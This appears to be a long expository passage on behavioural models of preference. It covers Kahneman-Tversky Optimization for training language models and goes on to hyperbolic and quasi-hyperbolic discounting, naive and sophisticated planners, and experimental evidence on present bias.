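The best-known use of prospect theory in machine learning is in training language models. These models assign a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and developers use feedback to make good responses more probable. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs pairs of responses to the same prompt, labelled with which is better. It assumes that raters choose between them by the Boltzmann-rational rule. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each response, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

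KTO defines the reward of a response from the model's own probabilities:

r = ln(probability under the model in training ÷ probability under the starting model)

The value of the response is then

v = λ_D × σ(c × (r − z₀)) for a good response

v = λ_U × σ(c × (z₀ − r)) for a bad response

Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, c sets how quickly the value levels off, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights on good ("desirable") and bad ("undesirable") responses. Training minimises the average of λ_D − v over good responses and λ_U − v over bad ones.

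With the default c of 0.1 and a weight of 1, a good response has a value of 0.50 when its r equals the reference point z₀. Raising r by 10 increases the value to 0.73. Raising r from 50 to 60 above the reference point adds only 0.004, so training has little effect on such a response and mostly changes others.

The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the responses that the model in training would give to the prompt, which is the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The idea is that people judge a response against everything the model might have written. Computing z₀ exactly would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues pair each prompt in a small batch with a response to a different prompt, average r over these mismatched pairs, and replace any negative result with zero. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased.

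Raters never see the ratio of probabilities used to compute r, but a standard training objective justifies applying prospect theory to r. This objective rewards good responses and penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. For a model that optimises it perfectly, r equals the rater's reward divided by the strength of the penalty, minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. So r can stand in for the rater's reward at the end of successful training, but not necessarily before.

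KTO keeps the reference point and S-shape of the 1992 function but changes most of the rest. It replaces the power function, whose exponent made training numerically unstable, with the logistic function, which, unlike the power function, has an upper limit. It omits probability weighting because raters don't see the probabilities of the possible responses. Its weights λ_D and λ_U depend on whether a response is labelled good or bad, whereas λ in the 1992 theory depends on whether the outcome is above or below the reference point. These conditions coincide only when every good response is above the reference point and every bad one is below it.

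KTO has no loss aversion by default, since its weights for good and bad responses are both 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the method by saying that a thumbs-down should have more effect than a thumbs-up, but lists the same equal defaults. For most tasks, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good responses between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. They suggest giving bad responses more total weight only for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters most.

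In the researchers' experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. When both methods skipped the usual preliminary training on example responses, KTO was significantly better for two of the Llama models, while the Pythia models showed no significant difference. KTO also did at least as well as DPO on a Llama model after the researchers discarded 90 per cent of the good responses and gave the remaining good ones more weight.

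They also trained one model, Zephyr-β-SFT, with several versions of the loss. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a test of school mathematics (GSM8K) and a set of difficult reasoning tasks (BBH):

| Training method | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO with default settings | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with diminishing sensitivity on both sides replaced by a concave curve | 42.5 | 43.2 |
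| KTO with a linear value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with bad responses weighted twice as much | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO with good responses weighted twice as much | 43.0 | 45.3 |

### Whether KTO's success is evidence about raters

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that methods like KTO and DPO work partly because they reflect human biases in decision-making. The table gives this some support, since removing the reference point or the S-shape made the results worse. But the version closest to the 1992 estimate of loss aversion, which weights bad responses twice as much as good ones, did much worse than the default on both tests, though it did slightly better on a separate coding test (32.2 against 30.9 per cent).

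The S-shape may help by limiting the influence of wrong labels, which would be useful even if every rater maximised expected utility. A response has little effect on training where the curve is nearly flat. If someone has labelled a terrible response as good, the model will tend to give it a very low r, so KTO will largely ignore it. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove this property and offer it as one explanation of their results, but they warn that KTO may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

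A further difficulty is that some of the labels don't come from people. UltraFeedback, the dataset behind the table, contains judgements by an AI model. These judgements are comparisons, which the researchers converted to labels by calling the preferred response good and the other bad. They call this assumption naive, since both responses may be good. *Step-KTO* (2025) uses the loss to train models on mathematics, with a program that labels a solution good if its final answer matches the correct one. The program has no reference point and no feelings about losses, so success with its labels can't be evidence that human raters follow prospect theory.

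Other recent work treats KTO as a general tool for learning from binary labels. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it to train models that write code. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) applies it to a classifier that gives each input a probability p of being good. If the starting model always gives 50 per cent, the loss is close to that of logistic regression, except that the reference point multiplies the log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), by 1 − p.

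The most favourable evidence for the psychological interpretation is that human judges preferred KTO's responses to DPO's by a wider margin than an AI judge did. Ethayarajh and colleagues connect this result with a proof that pairwise comparisons can't determine how much value a rater gets from a response. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change which response a rater prefers, but it can move responses from below a fixed reference point to above it. Training on comparisons could therefore miss something people care about, but the judges' preference doesn't show that KTO captures it.

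Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that the value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different" from the one for judging text, and they leave the right function as an open question. To test directly whether prospect theory describes how people rate text, researchers would have to study the raters. They could show people the same response after a series of better or worse ones to see whether the reference point moves, and measure whether a drop in quality changes ratings more than an equal improvement. They could then check whether a value function fitted to those ratings predicts new raters' judgements better than the Boltzmann-rational model does.

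## Hyperbolic discounting as a model of choice over time

Exponential discounting discounts each day of delay by the same proportion. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) describe a choice it can't easily explain, between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They expect that virtually everyone asked in February would prefer the seven hours, but that on 1 April most people would be inclined to put the work off.

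Hyperbolic discounting allows for this by giving a reward t days away the weight

1 ÷ (1 + kt)

The weight on a delayed reward falls steeply over the first days and slowly after that. In the 1960s, Chung and Herrnstein proposed a simpler curve, 1/t, based on experiments on animals, but it makes an immediate reward infinitely valuable. *Specious Reward* (Ainslie, 1975) used a curve of this general shape to explain impulsive behaviour. The form with k, 1/(1 + kt), comes from the psychologist James Mazur, who tested it on pigeons in 1987.

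Mazur's pigeons chose between a small amount of food after a fixed delay and a larger amount after a delay that he varied until they were indifferent. Suppose the larger amount is three times the smaller. Under hyperbolic discounting, the two are equally attractive when

longer delay = 3 × shorter delay + 2/k

Each extra second of waiting for the small amount therefore offsets three extra seconds for the large one, whereas under exponential discounting it would offset only one. The hyperbolic equation described the pigeons' choices better than the exponential one.

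Economists mostly use an approximation called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. An immediate reward has a weight of 1, and a reward t periods away has a weight of

β × δ^t

where β (beta) is below 1. Phelps and Pollak introduced this formula in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of later ones. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to a single person's present and future, because it imitates the hyperbola while keeping most of the mathematical convenience of exponential discounting. The table compares the three curves, using the values of β and δ that Laibson chose for a graph:

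| Delay in days | Exponential (δ = 0.9) | Hyperbolic (k = 1) | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.6, δ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.594 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.333 | 0.588 |
| 30 | 0.042 | 0.032 | 0.444 |
| 31 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.439 |

### Preference reversal

Suppose a person with a k of 1 per day can have $100 now or $110 tomorrow. The $110 is worth 110 ÷ 2 = $55 to them, so they take the $100. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, the $100 is worth 100 ÷ 31 = $3.23 and the $110 is worth 110 ÷ 32 = $3.44, so they prefer to wait for the $110. When day 30 arrives, they change their mind and take the $100. Evans and colleagues use the same amounts and dates as an illustration.

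This person prefers the $110 when the $100 is more than nine days away, and the $100 when it is less than nine days away. An exponential discounter prefers the $110 if δ is above 100/110, or about 0.91, and the $100 if δ is below that, however far away the rewards are.

Hyperbolic discounting doesn't produce a reversal for every pair of rewards. With a k below 0.1 per day, the person would take the $110 even when the $100 was available immediately. A k of 1 implies far steeper discounting of money than most people show, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

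In the quasi-hyperbolic model, the switch comes only when the smaller reward is available immediately. With the values in the table, $110 tomorrow is worth 65, so the person takes $100 today. If the $100 is even one day away, they prefer to wait for the $110. An analyst using this model therefore has to decide how long "now" lasts. If a period is a month, a reward due tomorrow may count as immediate, and the model can't represent a temptation that lasts an hour.

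### Why only exponential discounting is consistent

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a person who plans how to spread consumption over time and may revise the plan later. Strotz proved that only a person who discounts exponentially will always confirm the original plan.

Let d(t) be the weight a person gives to a reward t days away. Today, the weight of day 31 relative to day 30 is d(31)/d(30). On day 30, those dates are one day and zero days away, so the relative weight is d(1)/d(0). If the two ratios differ, the person will rank some pairs of rewards one way today and the other way on day 30. With a k of 1, the ratios are 0.97 and 0.50, so the person's choice reverses whenever the smaller reward, on day 30, is worth between 50 and 97 per cent of the larger one, on day 31. Only exponential discounting, in which each further day of delay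 multiplies the weight by the same factor, rules out reversals for all dates.

The result applies to discounting that depends on distance from the present, which Strotz contrasts with caring about a calendar date. Someone who looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday can give that day extra weight without inconsistency, since the date does not change as time passes.

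A hyperbolic curve can also arise without inconsistency. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) describes a person who thinks a promised reward may fall through. The risk is the same each day, but the person doesn't know how large it is. If their beliefs about the daily risk follow an exponential distribution with a mean of k, the chance that the reward is still available after t days is exactly 1/(1 + kt). The curve flattens because a promise that has lasted a month probably has a low daily risk of falling through.

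With a k of 1, this person also takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, and prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. But if both offers still stand on day 30, the person has learnt that the risk is low. They now put the chance that the $110 will still be available a day later at 31/32, as they would have predicted at the start, so they still wait for it. An analyst who asks about both pairs of dates on the same day therefore can't tell whether the person is inconsistent, and has to offer the second choice again on day 30 to find out.

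### How a person treats their future selves

The discount curve doesn't determine how a person deals with future changes in their own preferences. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a choice about a gym membership. The person can go home or buy a membership, which has a reward of −1. If they buy it, at the next step they can go home, which has a reward of 0, or exercise, which has a reward of −16 and brings a reward of 30 one step later. A reward t steps away is multiplied by 1/(1 + t).

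From the start, buying and then exercising is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1

At the gym door, the membership is already paid for, and exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

Going home is worth 0 at either point. The person therefore wants to buy and exercise at the start, but wants to go home once they reach the door. Skalse and Abate distinguish three types of agent:

- A **resolute** agent carries out the plan that was best at the start. At the door, it still measures delays from the start, so exercising is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = +2. It buys and exercises.
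- A **naive** agent works out the best plan afresh at each step and takes the first action of that plan, without foreseeing that it may later abandon the rest. It buys, then goes home.
- A **sophisticated** agent predicts what it will want later and chooses the best action given that prediction. It knows that it would go home from the gym, which makes buying worth −1, so it doesn't buy.

The naive agent pays for a membership and doesn't exercise, which is the one outcome nobody would choose. The sophisticated agent doesn't waste the fee but also misses the benefit of exercise, so an observer could easily mistake it for an agent that doesn't value fitness.

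Skalse and Abate prove that the three types coincide under exponential discounting. With a δ of 0.5, for instance, exercising is again worth −1 at the door, but the full plan is worth −1.5 at the start, so all three types go home without buying.

In Evans and colleagues' program for simulating diners, naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they simulate their own later choices. The naive agent counts delays from today, while the sophisticated agent resets the delay to zero, as it will when it makes the later choice. A diner who sets out for the vegetarian cafe but ends up at a donut shop may be naive. A sophisticated diner with similar tastes takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If there is no such route, the sophisticated diner either predicts that they will resist the donuts or goes straight to another donut shop nearer their starting point.

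A resolute agent has to remember when it made its plan, because its action in a given state can depend on how much time has passed. For a sophisticated agent, more than one prediction can be self-fulfilling. If the benefit of exercise were 32, the agent would be indifferent at the door between exercising and going home, and it would buy the membership only if it expected to exercise. Skalse and Abate settle such cases by assuming that the agent chooses equally good actions equally often. Buying the membership is then worth about 0.33, so the agent buys it.

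### Procrastination and partial naivety

Most people probably fall somewhere between fully naive and fully sophisticated. Someone may know that they tend to put things off and still underestimate how much. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, model this by adding a second number, the present-bias factor that the person expects to have in future. A sophisticated person expects the true β, a naive person expects 1, and a partially naive person expects a value in between.

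Suppose completing a form takes an effort of 10 and brings a benefit of 3 a day from the following day. Let β be 0.7 and δ be 1. The discounted total of effort and lost benefit is 10 if the person completes the form today, and 0.7 × (10 + 3) = 9.1 if they leave it until tomorrow, since both are then in the future. A naive person leaves it until tomorrow, and makes the same decision every day. A sophisticated person realises that tomorrow's self may delay too. Waiting two days would bring the total to 0.7 × (10 + 6) = 11.2, which is more than 10, so they put the form off for one day at most.

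A partially naive person who expects a β of 0.8 predicts that delay will look worse tomorrow, at 0.8 × 13 = 10.4, and that they will therefore do the form then, but they never do. Someone who expects a β of 0.75 correctly predicts that they could be tempted to delay tomorrow, and behaves like the sophisticated person. But if a form with the same benefit took an effort of only 8, this second person would also put it off for ever. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that severe procrastination requires some minimum degree of naivety in any given situation, but that any degree of naivety, however slight, produces it in some situations.

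They also show that an attractive new option can stop a person from doing anything. Suppose a naive saver with a β of 0.7 can join a simple pension plan that takes an effort of 4 and gives a benefit of 3 a day. The saver sees waiting a day as a loss of 4.9, which is 0.7 × (4 + 3), and so joins at once. If the employer then adds a better plan that takes an effort of 10 to research and gives a benefit of 4 a day, the saver prefers it but sees waiting a day as a loss of only 9.8, which is 0.7 × (10 + 4). Every day the saver plans to join the better plan tomorrow, and ends up in neither. An observer who assumed consistent preferences might conclude that the saver didn't want a pension.

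Foresight helps when acting takes immediate effort, as with the form, but it can hurt when acting brings an immediate reward. Suppose a bottle of wine would be worth 4 this year, 6 next year, 10 in the third year and 16 in the fourth, with a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1. A naive owner plans to wait for the fourth year but opens the bottle in the third, because 10 now is worth more than half of 16. A sophisticated owner foresees this, so in the second year they would compare 6 now with half of 10 and open the bottle then. They foresee that too, so in the first year they compare 4 now with half of 6 and open it immediately. The sophisticated owner therefore looks more impatient, even though the two have identical preferences.

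### Commitment

The sophisticated owner could give the bottle to a friend who will return it in the fourth year. In the first year, this arrangement is worth 8 to them and drinking the wine at once is worth 4, so they would give up as much as 4 to arrange it. The naive owner expects to wait until the fourth year anyway, so they would give up nothing.

Strotz called this strategy precommitment and gave his own salary as an example. He chose to receive it over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on the earlier payments. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* cites the economist Alfred Marshall's older observation that poor people bought coal and alcohol in small amounts when a larger stock would have been cheaper. When precommitment is not possible, a sophisticated person can only choose the best plan they will actually carry out, which Strotz called consistent planning.

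O'Donoghue and Rabin treat the use of commitment devices as evidence of sophistication, because a naive person sees no reason to remove options they don't expect to choose. But using one doesn't show that the person is fully sophisticated. At the gym door, going home beats exercising by 1, so it would take a forfeit of more than 1 to make the person exercise. Someone who expected the difference to be only 0.5 might agree to a forfeit of 0.6, then go home anyway and lose the forfeit too.

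Commitment may not require foresight. In 1974 Ainslie reported an experiment in which ten pigeons could peck a key for a small amount of food immediately, or refrain and get a larger amount later. Most pecked on more than 95 per cent of trials. When the pigeons could remove the immediate option by pecking another key beforehand, three of the ten learnt to do so consistently, and they ignored that key when it had no such effect. These birds may simply have learnt which key led to more food. Laibson (2018) suggests that naive people could similarly choose commitment based on how past choices felt, without forecasting their own behaviour.

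The evidence from real purchases is harder to interpret. Laibson reports that American households held $28.5 trillion in domestic assets at the end of 1994, over two thirds of it in forms that are hard to turn into cash, such as pensions and houses. These assets can protect savings from temptation, but people also buy them to live in or for the returns. Conversely, someone who avoids commitment isn't necessarily naive. Strotz thought uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities was the main reason people don't commit themselves more often.

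People may commit themselves in advance even if their preferences don't change over time. Gul and Pesendorfer explain this behaviour by assuming that preferences are consistent but resisting temptation takes effort. On their account, someone who could walk past a donut shop without stopping, but only with effort, may take a longer route to avoid that effort.

People can also commit themselves without an outside device. Ainslie proposes that a person may treat today's choice as a test case for similar future choices. Suppose each step in the gym example is a day, and the person at the door believes that they will exercise next week only if they exercise today. Viewed from today, next week's visit is worth −16/8 + 30/9 = +1.33, which outweighs the −1 for today's visit, so they exercise. Under exponential discounting, adding further visits could never change the decision, because if today's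 visit isn't worth making, next week's wouldn't look worth making either.

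## How well hyperbolic discounting describes human choices

The claim that people discount hyperbolically combines three claims: measured discount rates fall with delay, people reverse their choices as a date approaches, and people place extra weight on the present. Each can be true without the others. In an example from Schultheis and colleagues, someone who doubts that a promised reward will arrive can have a falling discount rate but never reverse a choice. Someone with a constant discount rate may reverse a choice because they have run out of cash when the date arrives. Discount rates could also fall between the second year and the third without people placing extra weight on the present.

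### Discount rates and delay

In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) gave 13,629 people in 61 countries hypothetical choices between sums in their own currency. Americans first chose between $500 immediately and $550 in a year. If they took the $500, the later sum rose to $600 and then, if they still took the $500, to $750. If they chose to wait, it fell to $510 and then $505. Another question delayed both payments by a year, to identify people who would take the smaller sum when it was immediate but wait for the larger one when both were delayed.

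Ruggeri and colleagues found people with this pattern in every country. It was less common than discounting gains more than losses, which 40 per cent of participants did, and more common than becoming more patient when the sums were larger (14 per cent). But 46 per cent showed none of the anomalies the study looked for. The researchers call the pattern "present bias", although comparing the first year with the second can't show that the present moment is special. It also can't show that anyone would change their mind, because participants answered all the questions in one sitting.

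Economic conditions also affected the answers. People in countries with very high inflation strongly preferred immediate gains, but they discounted payments they had to make less extremely. An analyst who ignored inflation would mistake a sensible response to rising prices for impatience.

A measured discount rate can also fall with delay because of how people judge long intervals. Suppose a person considers $100 in one year as good as $80 today, and $100 in two years as good as $80 in one year. Together, these answers imply that $100 in two years is worth $64 today, but when asked directly, the person says $75. Their yearly discount factor appears to be 0.80 over one year and 0.87 over two, as if they discounted hyperbolically. But they treat the first and second years alike, so they have no reason to reverse a choice as time passes.

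Daniel Read tested this idea, subadditive discounting, in 2001. In all three experiments, people discounted more over an interval when he divided it into parts, and he found no evidence that they discounted later parts less than earlier ones. Ruggeri and colleagues asked about the first year, the second year and both together, and found subadditive discounting in 10.7 per cent of participants. They used a stricter criterion for it than for the other anomalies.

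### Whether people change their minds

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, offered first-year students at the University of British Columbia choices between sooner and later payments, during weekly tutorials that they had to attend anyway. On the first day, each student chose between $100 immediately and a range of sums a week later, up to $110. The sum at which they switched to the later payment shows how much extra they needed to wait. They also chose between $100 in week 4 and the same range of sums in week 5. In week 4, Halevy asked them to choose between those two dates again.

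This gives three amounts for each student, and comparing them tests three properties:

- **Stationarity:** on the first day, the student needs the same amount to wait from today to next week as from week 4 to week 5.
- **Time consistency:** the student gives the same answer about weeks 4 and 5 on both occasions.
- **Time invariance:** the student is as willing to wait a week in week 4 as on the first day.

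Any two of these properties imply the third. Economists usually assume time invariance, and then a person whose choices violate stationarity must also be inconsistent over time. Halevy's 117 students often violated this assumption:

| Which of the three amounts were equal | Students |
|---|---|
| All three | 41 |
| Only the two from the first day (stationary but inconsistent) | 25 |
| Only the two about weeks 4 and 5 (consistent but not stationary) | 15 |
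| Only the two about "today or next week" (time invariant but inconsistent) | 12 |
| None | 24 |

Hyperbolic discounting predicts that students will fall into the group of 12 and need more money to wait when the $100 is immediate, but only three students did both. Of the 61 students who changed their minds about weeks 4 and 5, 37 became less patient and 24 became more patient, which is not significantly different from an even split. Of the 22 who had looked present-biased on the first day, eight gave the same answer about weeks 4 and 5 when they faced the choice again.

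Halevy suggests that many students changed their minds because they needed cash. Of the 37 who became less patient, 18 had taken the immediate $100 every time in at least one set of choices, even when they could have had $110 a week later. Some of the other changes may be noise, since a one-dollar difference counted as a change. If we ignore differences of one dollar, about 60 per cent of the students were consistent. Halevy repeated the experiment with 59 students who did not know they would face the same choice again, and the results were similar.

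These results concern small sums and a delay of one week, so they don't rule out reversals when the temptation is stronger.

### The weight on the present

Many recent estimates of the present-bias factor β, which is 1 for someone with no present bias, come from the convex time budget method. Participants divide a sum between an earlier and a later date, and any money left for the later date earns interest. Researchers vary the dates and interest rates to estimate β, δ and the curvature of the utility function together.

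Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, combined 220 such estimates from 28 articles. They calculated the average in two ways. One gives precise estimates more weight, and the other also allows the true β to differ between studies and between estimates within a study:

| Type of reward | Average β, weighted by precision | Average β, allowing for differences |
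|---|---|---|
| All | 0.994 | 0.952 |
| Money | 0.994 | 0.976 |
| Effort | 0.907 | 0.880 |

If δ is close to 1, a person with a β of 0.98 will reverse their choice only when the smaller reward is worth at least 98 per cent of the larger one. With a β of 0.88, the threshold is 88 per cent. Laibson drew his curve with a β of 0.6, which is far lower than either value.

Imai and colleagues found signs that researchers had reported strong present bias more readily than weak or no present bias. Two methods of correcting for this gave a β for effort of 0.90 and 0.93, but a third gave 0.99, which is statistically indistinguishable from no present bias. There were only 24 estimates for effort, from nine studies, too few to settle which correction is right. The published version of the *Meta-Analysis* (2021) also reports that correcting for selective reporting weakens the difference in present bias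 between money and other rewards.

The delay before an "immediate" payment may explain part of the weak result for money. Collecting money later usually takes more trouble than receiving it on the spot, so many researchers delay the earliest payment slightly to make the options equally convenient. *How soon is now?* points out that this delay may remove the temptation they want to measure. Imai and colleagues found more present bias in studies that paid participants by the end of the session than in those that promised payment within the day.

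### Why choices over money can mislead

A more basic problem is that people don't consume money when they receive it. Suppose someone can have $100 today or $110 in a month, and can borrow at 2 per cent a month. However impatient they are, they should choose the $110, because they can borrow $100 to spend today, repay $102 when the $110 arrives and have $8 left over. Their choice shows that they can borrow for less than 10 per cent a month, but not how much they value consumption today relative to consumption later. Someone who can't borrow and has a bill to pay may take the $100 even if they are patient.

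Many experimental economists reply that participants ignore their outside finances and treat each payment as if they would consume it when it arrives. But if that were true, experiments with money should find about as much present bias as experiments with effort. *Measuring Time Preferences*, a 2020 review by Cohen, Ericson, Laibson and White, therefore distinguishes the rate of return a person requires on a payment, which these experiments measure directly, from the person's discounting of utility. Inferring that discounting from the required rate of return takes further assumptions about the person's finances and spending.

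Participants may also doubt that a later payment will come. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) describes an experiment in which Andreoni and Sprenger controlled this risk. When the early payment was certain and the later one had an 80 per cent chance of arriving, people preferred the early payment. When both chances were halved, to 50 and 40 per cent, people appeared more patient. Expected utility can't explain this change, just as it can't explain how people chose between 3,000 and 4,000 pounds in Kahneman and Tversky's work.

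Probability weighting can explain the difference. On the 1992 curve for gains, the later payment has 61 per cent of the weight of the early one in the first case and 88 per cent in the second. An analyst who left the risk out of the model would interpret the difference as present bias. Prospect theory and hyperbolic discounting can therefore explain the same choice between dated payments, and to tell which one applies, the analyst needs to know how much the person trusts the payer.

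### Choices over work

Augenblick and colleagues avoided most of these problems by asking people when they wanted to work. They recruited 102 participants at the University of California, Berkeley, for seven weeks. Each task was to transcribe a line of blurred Greek letters or clear four rows in Tetris, and took just under a minute on average. Participants who completed everything received $100 in the last week, so they chose when to work but not how much to earn. They couldn't borrow or save tasks outside the experiment.

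In week 1, participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3. In week 2, they divided them again without seeing their earlier answers, and the researchers implemented one allocation from the two weeks. Each task done in week 2 reduced the number left for week 3 by between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the question. Every week, participants had to do ten tasks of each kind before making any allocation, so the work was fresh in their minds when they decided.

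Participants assigned about 9 per cent more tasks to week 2 when they decided a week ahead than when they decided on the day. Suppose that a person with a δ of 1 has 50 tasks, that one task now replaces one task later, and that the cost of effort rises with the square of the number of tasks. The person plans to do 25 tasks each week, but on the day does only 23 and leaves 27 for later. This corresponds to a β of 0.85. If the cost rises with the number of tasks to the power of 1.5 instead, the same shift corresponds to a β of 0.92. The estimate of β therefore depends on the cost curve, which is why the researchers varied the exchange rate between early and late tasks.

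The same participants showed almost no present bias on average when they divided cash payments. The published version of *Working over Time* also reports this contrast between money and effort.

Halevy objected that participants made the first decision about work in the laboratory and the second online. The lottery that decided which allocation counted may also have affected their choices. In a replication with different people in each condition, the researchers removed an imbalance in that lottery, and the shift in allocations was then significant only at high interest rates. *External and internal consistency of choices made in convex time budgets* also found that participants often responded to a change in the exchange rate in the wrong direction, especially in the replication data. Such mistakes make estimates of β less reliable, because the method depends on people's responses to the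 exchange rate.

A more recent experiment suggests that implementing one of a participant's choices at random may hide present bias rather than create it. In Reddinger (2025), workers divided 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, deciding either two days before the workday or when the work was imminent. The design included a decision that was certain to take effect immediately, and present bias was far greater when the consequence was certain. If others replicate this result, experiments that use such a lottery have probably underestimated the temptation people face when a decision takes effect at once.

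### Explanations without a discount curve

People may compare options one attribute at a time, first the money and then the wait, rather than calculate a discounted value for each option. When the choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, the difference between no delay and some delay stands out, so they may take the $100. When the same amounts are offered on days 30 and 31, the delays look nearly the same, so they take the extra $10. Hyperbolic discounting predicts the same choices, but people who choose this way don't use a discount curve.

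Ericson, White, Laibson and Cohen tested this explanation in 2015 with choices between dated sums of money. A model based on the absolute and relative differences in money and time predicted the choices better than exponential or hyperbolic discounting did. If people choose this way, how much a delay matters depends on the other option, and a discount rate estimated from one set of options may not apply to another.

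Enke, Graeber and Oprea proposed that the difficulty of discounting explains much of the hyperbolic pattern. Their experiments included tasks without delay, much like Oprea's riskless mirrors of lotteries, in which participants valued an immediate payment that the experimenters had reduced by a fixed percentage several times. Although the correct answers followed an exponential curve, participants' valuations were hyperbolic. People who made larger errors in these tasks also showed more of the usual anomalies when choosing between payments on different dates.

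Critics of Oprea's lottery mirrors argued that careless answers could produce such patterns, and the same argument applies here. Suppose each step reduces $100 by a tenth, and one participant in five picks a valuation at random from a list running from $0 to $100. The mean valuation is then $82 after one step, a reduction of 18 per cent, and $38 after ten, a reduction of only 9 per cent per step. To separate difficulty from carelessness, researchers would need to show that attentive people make the same errors.

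The tasks also differ from ordinary choices. In the tasks without delay, the experimenters set the rate of reduction, and the participant has to apply it. Someone choosing between a donut now and better health later has no rate to apply, and may not be calculating at all. Errors in the calculation also can't easily explain why Augenblick and colleagues' participants postponed work when the day came. They faced the same arithmetic in both weeks, so its difficulty should have affected both decisions similarly.

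The falling discount rates in money experiments have several plausible causes, but the shift in people's plans for work is harder to explain without some change in how they weigh immediate effort. An analyst therefore shouldn't apply a k or β estimated from choices over money to a person's diet or work habits.

### Naive and sophisticated people

Most evidence on whether people foresee their own present bias comes from whether they choose to commit themselves in advance. Augenblick and colleagues offered participants a commitment device that raised the chance that an allocation of work chosen in advance would count, rather than one chosen on the day. When the device was free, 59 per cent wanted it, and they tended to be the people who had shown present bias in their work, which suggests some foresight. But few would pay anything for it, which might suggest that people expected to need little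 help.

Their unwillingness to pay is weaker evidence of naivety than it looks. The person with a β of 0.85 plans to divide the tasks 25 and 25 but ends up with 23 and 27. If the burden of work grows with the square of the number of tasks, the uneven split makes the total burden, as judged in advance, less than 1 per cent higher. The difference is equivalent to about a sixth of one extra task, or less than ten seconds of work. A fully sophisticated person would therefore pay almost nothing for commitment, and the device on offer was worth even less because it only changed the odds that the plan would be carried out.

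Rates of commitment outside the laboratory vary widely. Halevy cites field studies in which 35 per cent of workers accepted pay schemes that committed them to work harder, but only 11 per cent of smokers accepted a savings account to help them quit. These figures don't give the proportion of sophisticated people, because some who declined may have had no present bias, and others may have expected to fail even with the commitment.

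Asking people to predict their own choices is a more direct way to measure how aware they are of their present bias. Augenblick and Rabin did this in a 2019 study of unpleasant work and found that participants anticipated little of their bias. An analyst who assumes that people are fully aware of their present bias would therefore be wrong about many of them, though the demand for free commitment suggests that some people are at least partly aware.

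Mistaken predictions can also cause inconsistency on their own. Someone who always expects more free time next week will keep postponing work and see no reason to commit, even if they give the present no extra weight. Gibson reports an experiment with real work that separated present bias from optimism by observing how people responded to information about their past choices. The results were compatible with optimism but ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistency.

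## Inferring rewards from a person who discounts hyperbolically

If someone is indifferent between $100 now and $110 in a month, exponential discounting implies a monthly discount factor of 100/110, or about 0.91. Over twelve months that compounds to 0.32, so $100 in a year should be worth $32 to them today. But if present bias alone causes the indifference, with a β of 0.91 and a δ of 1, the $100 in a year is worth $91. A hyperbolic curve with a k of 0.1 per month also fits the indifference, and under it the $100 is worth $45.

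The inferred rewards are wrong by the same factor. Suppose this person would pay at most $50 today for a treatment that will benefit them in a year. An analyst who assumes exponential discounting divides 50 by 0.32 and concludes that the benefit will be worth $157 to them when it arrives. If the person is actually present-biased, it will be worth $55, and if they follow the hyperbolic curve, it will be worth $110.

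An analyst therefore needs the right discount curve. When one choice leads to another, the analyst also needs to know whether the person foresees their own later choices.

### A model of the diner's later choices

Evans and colleagues built both into the model behind their simulated diners. It consists of two formulas that refer to each other:

P(action a in state s, at delay d) ∝ exp(η × EU(s, a, d))

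EU(s, a, d) = reward(s, a) ÷ (1 + kd) + expected EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the next action, and d is the number of steps between the moment of planning and the action. The diner makes every real choice at d = 0. Larger values of d occur only while the diner is working out where an action would lead.

To compute the expected term, the diner predicts a′ with the first formula, using a delay of d + 1 if naive and 0 if sophisticated.

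Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Let k be 1 and η be 2. As in Evans and colleagues' model, each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later. The donut shop gives 6 and then −4, and the cafe gives 3 and then 6. The short route passes the donut shop after one step and reaches the cafe after two, while a detour avoids the shop and reaches the cafe after three. The discounted values on the short route are:

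| | Seen from the start | Seen from the donut shop's door |
|---|---|---|
| Donut shop | 1.67 | 4.00 |
| Cafe | 2.50 | 3.50 |

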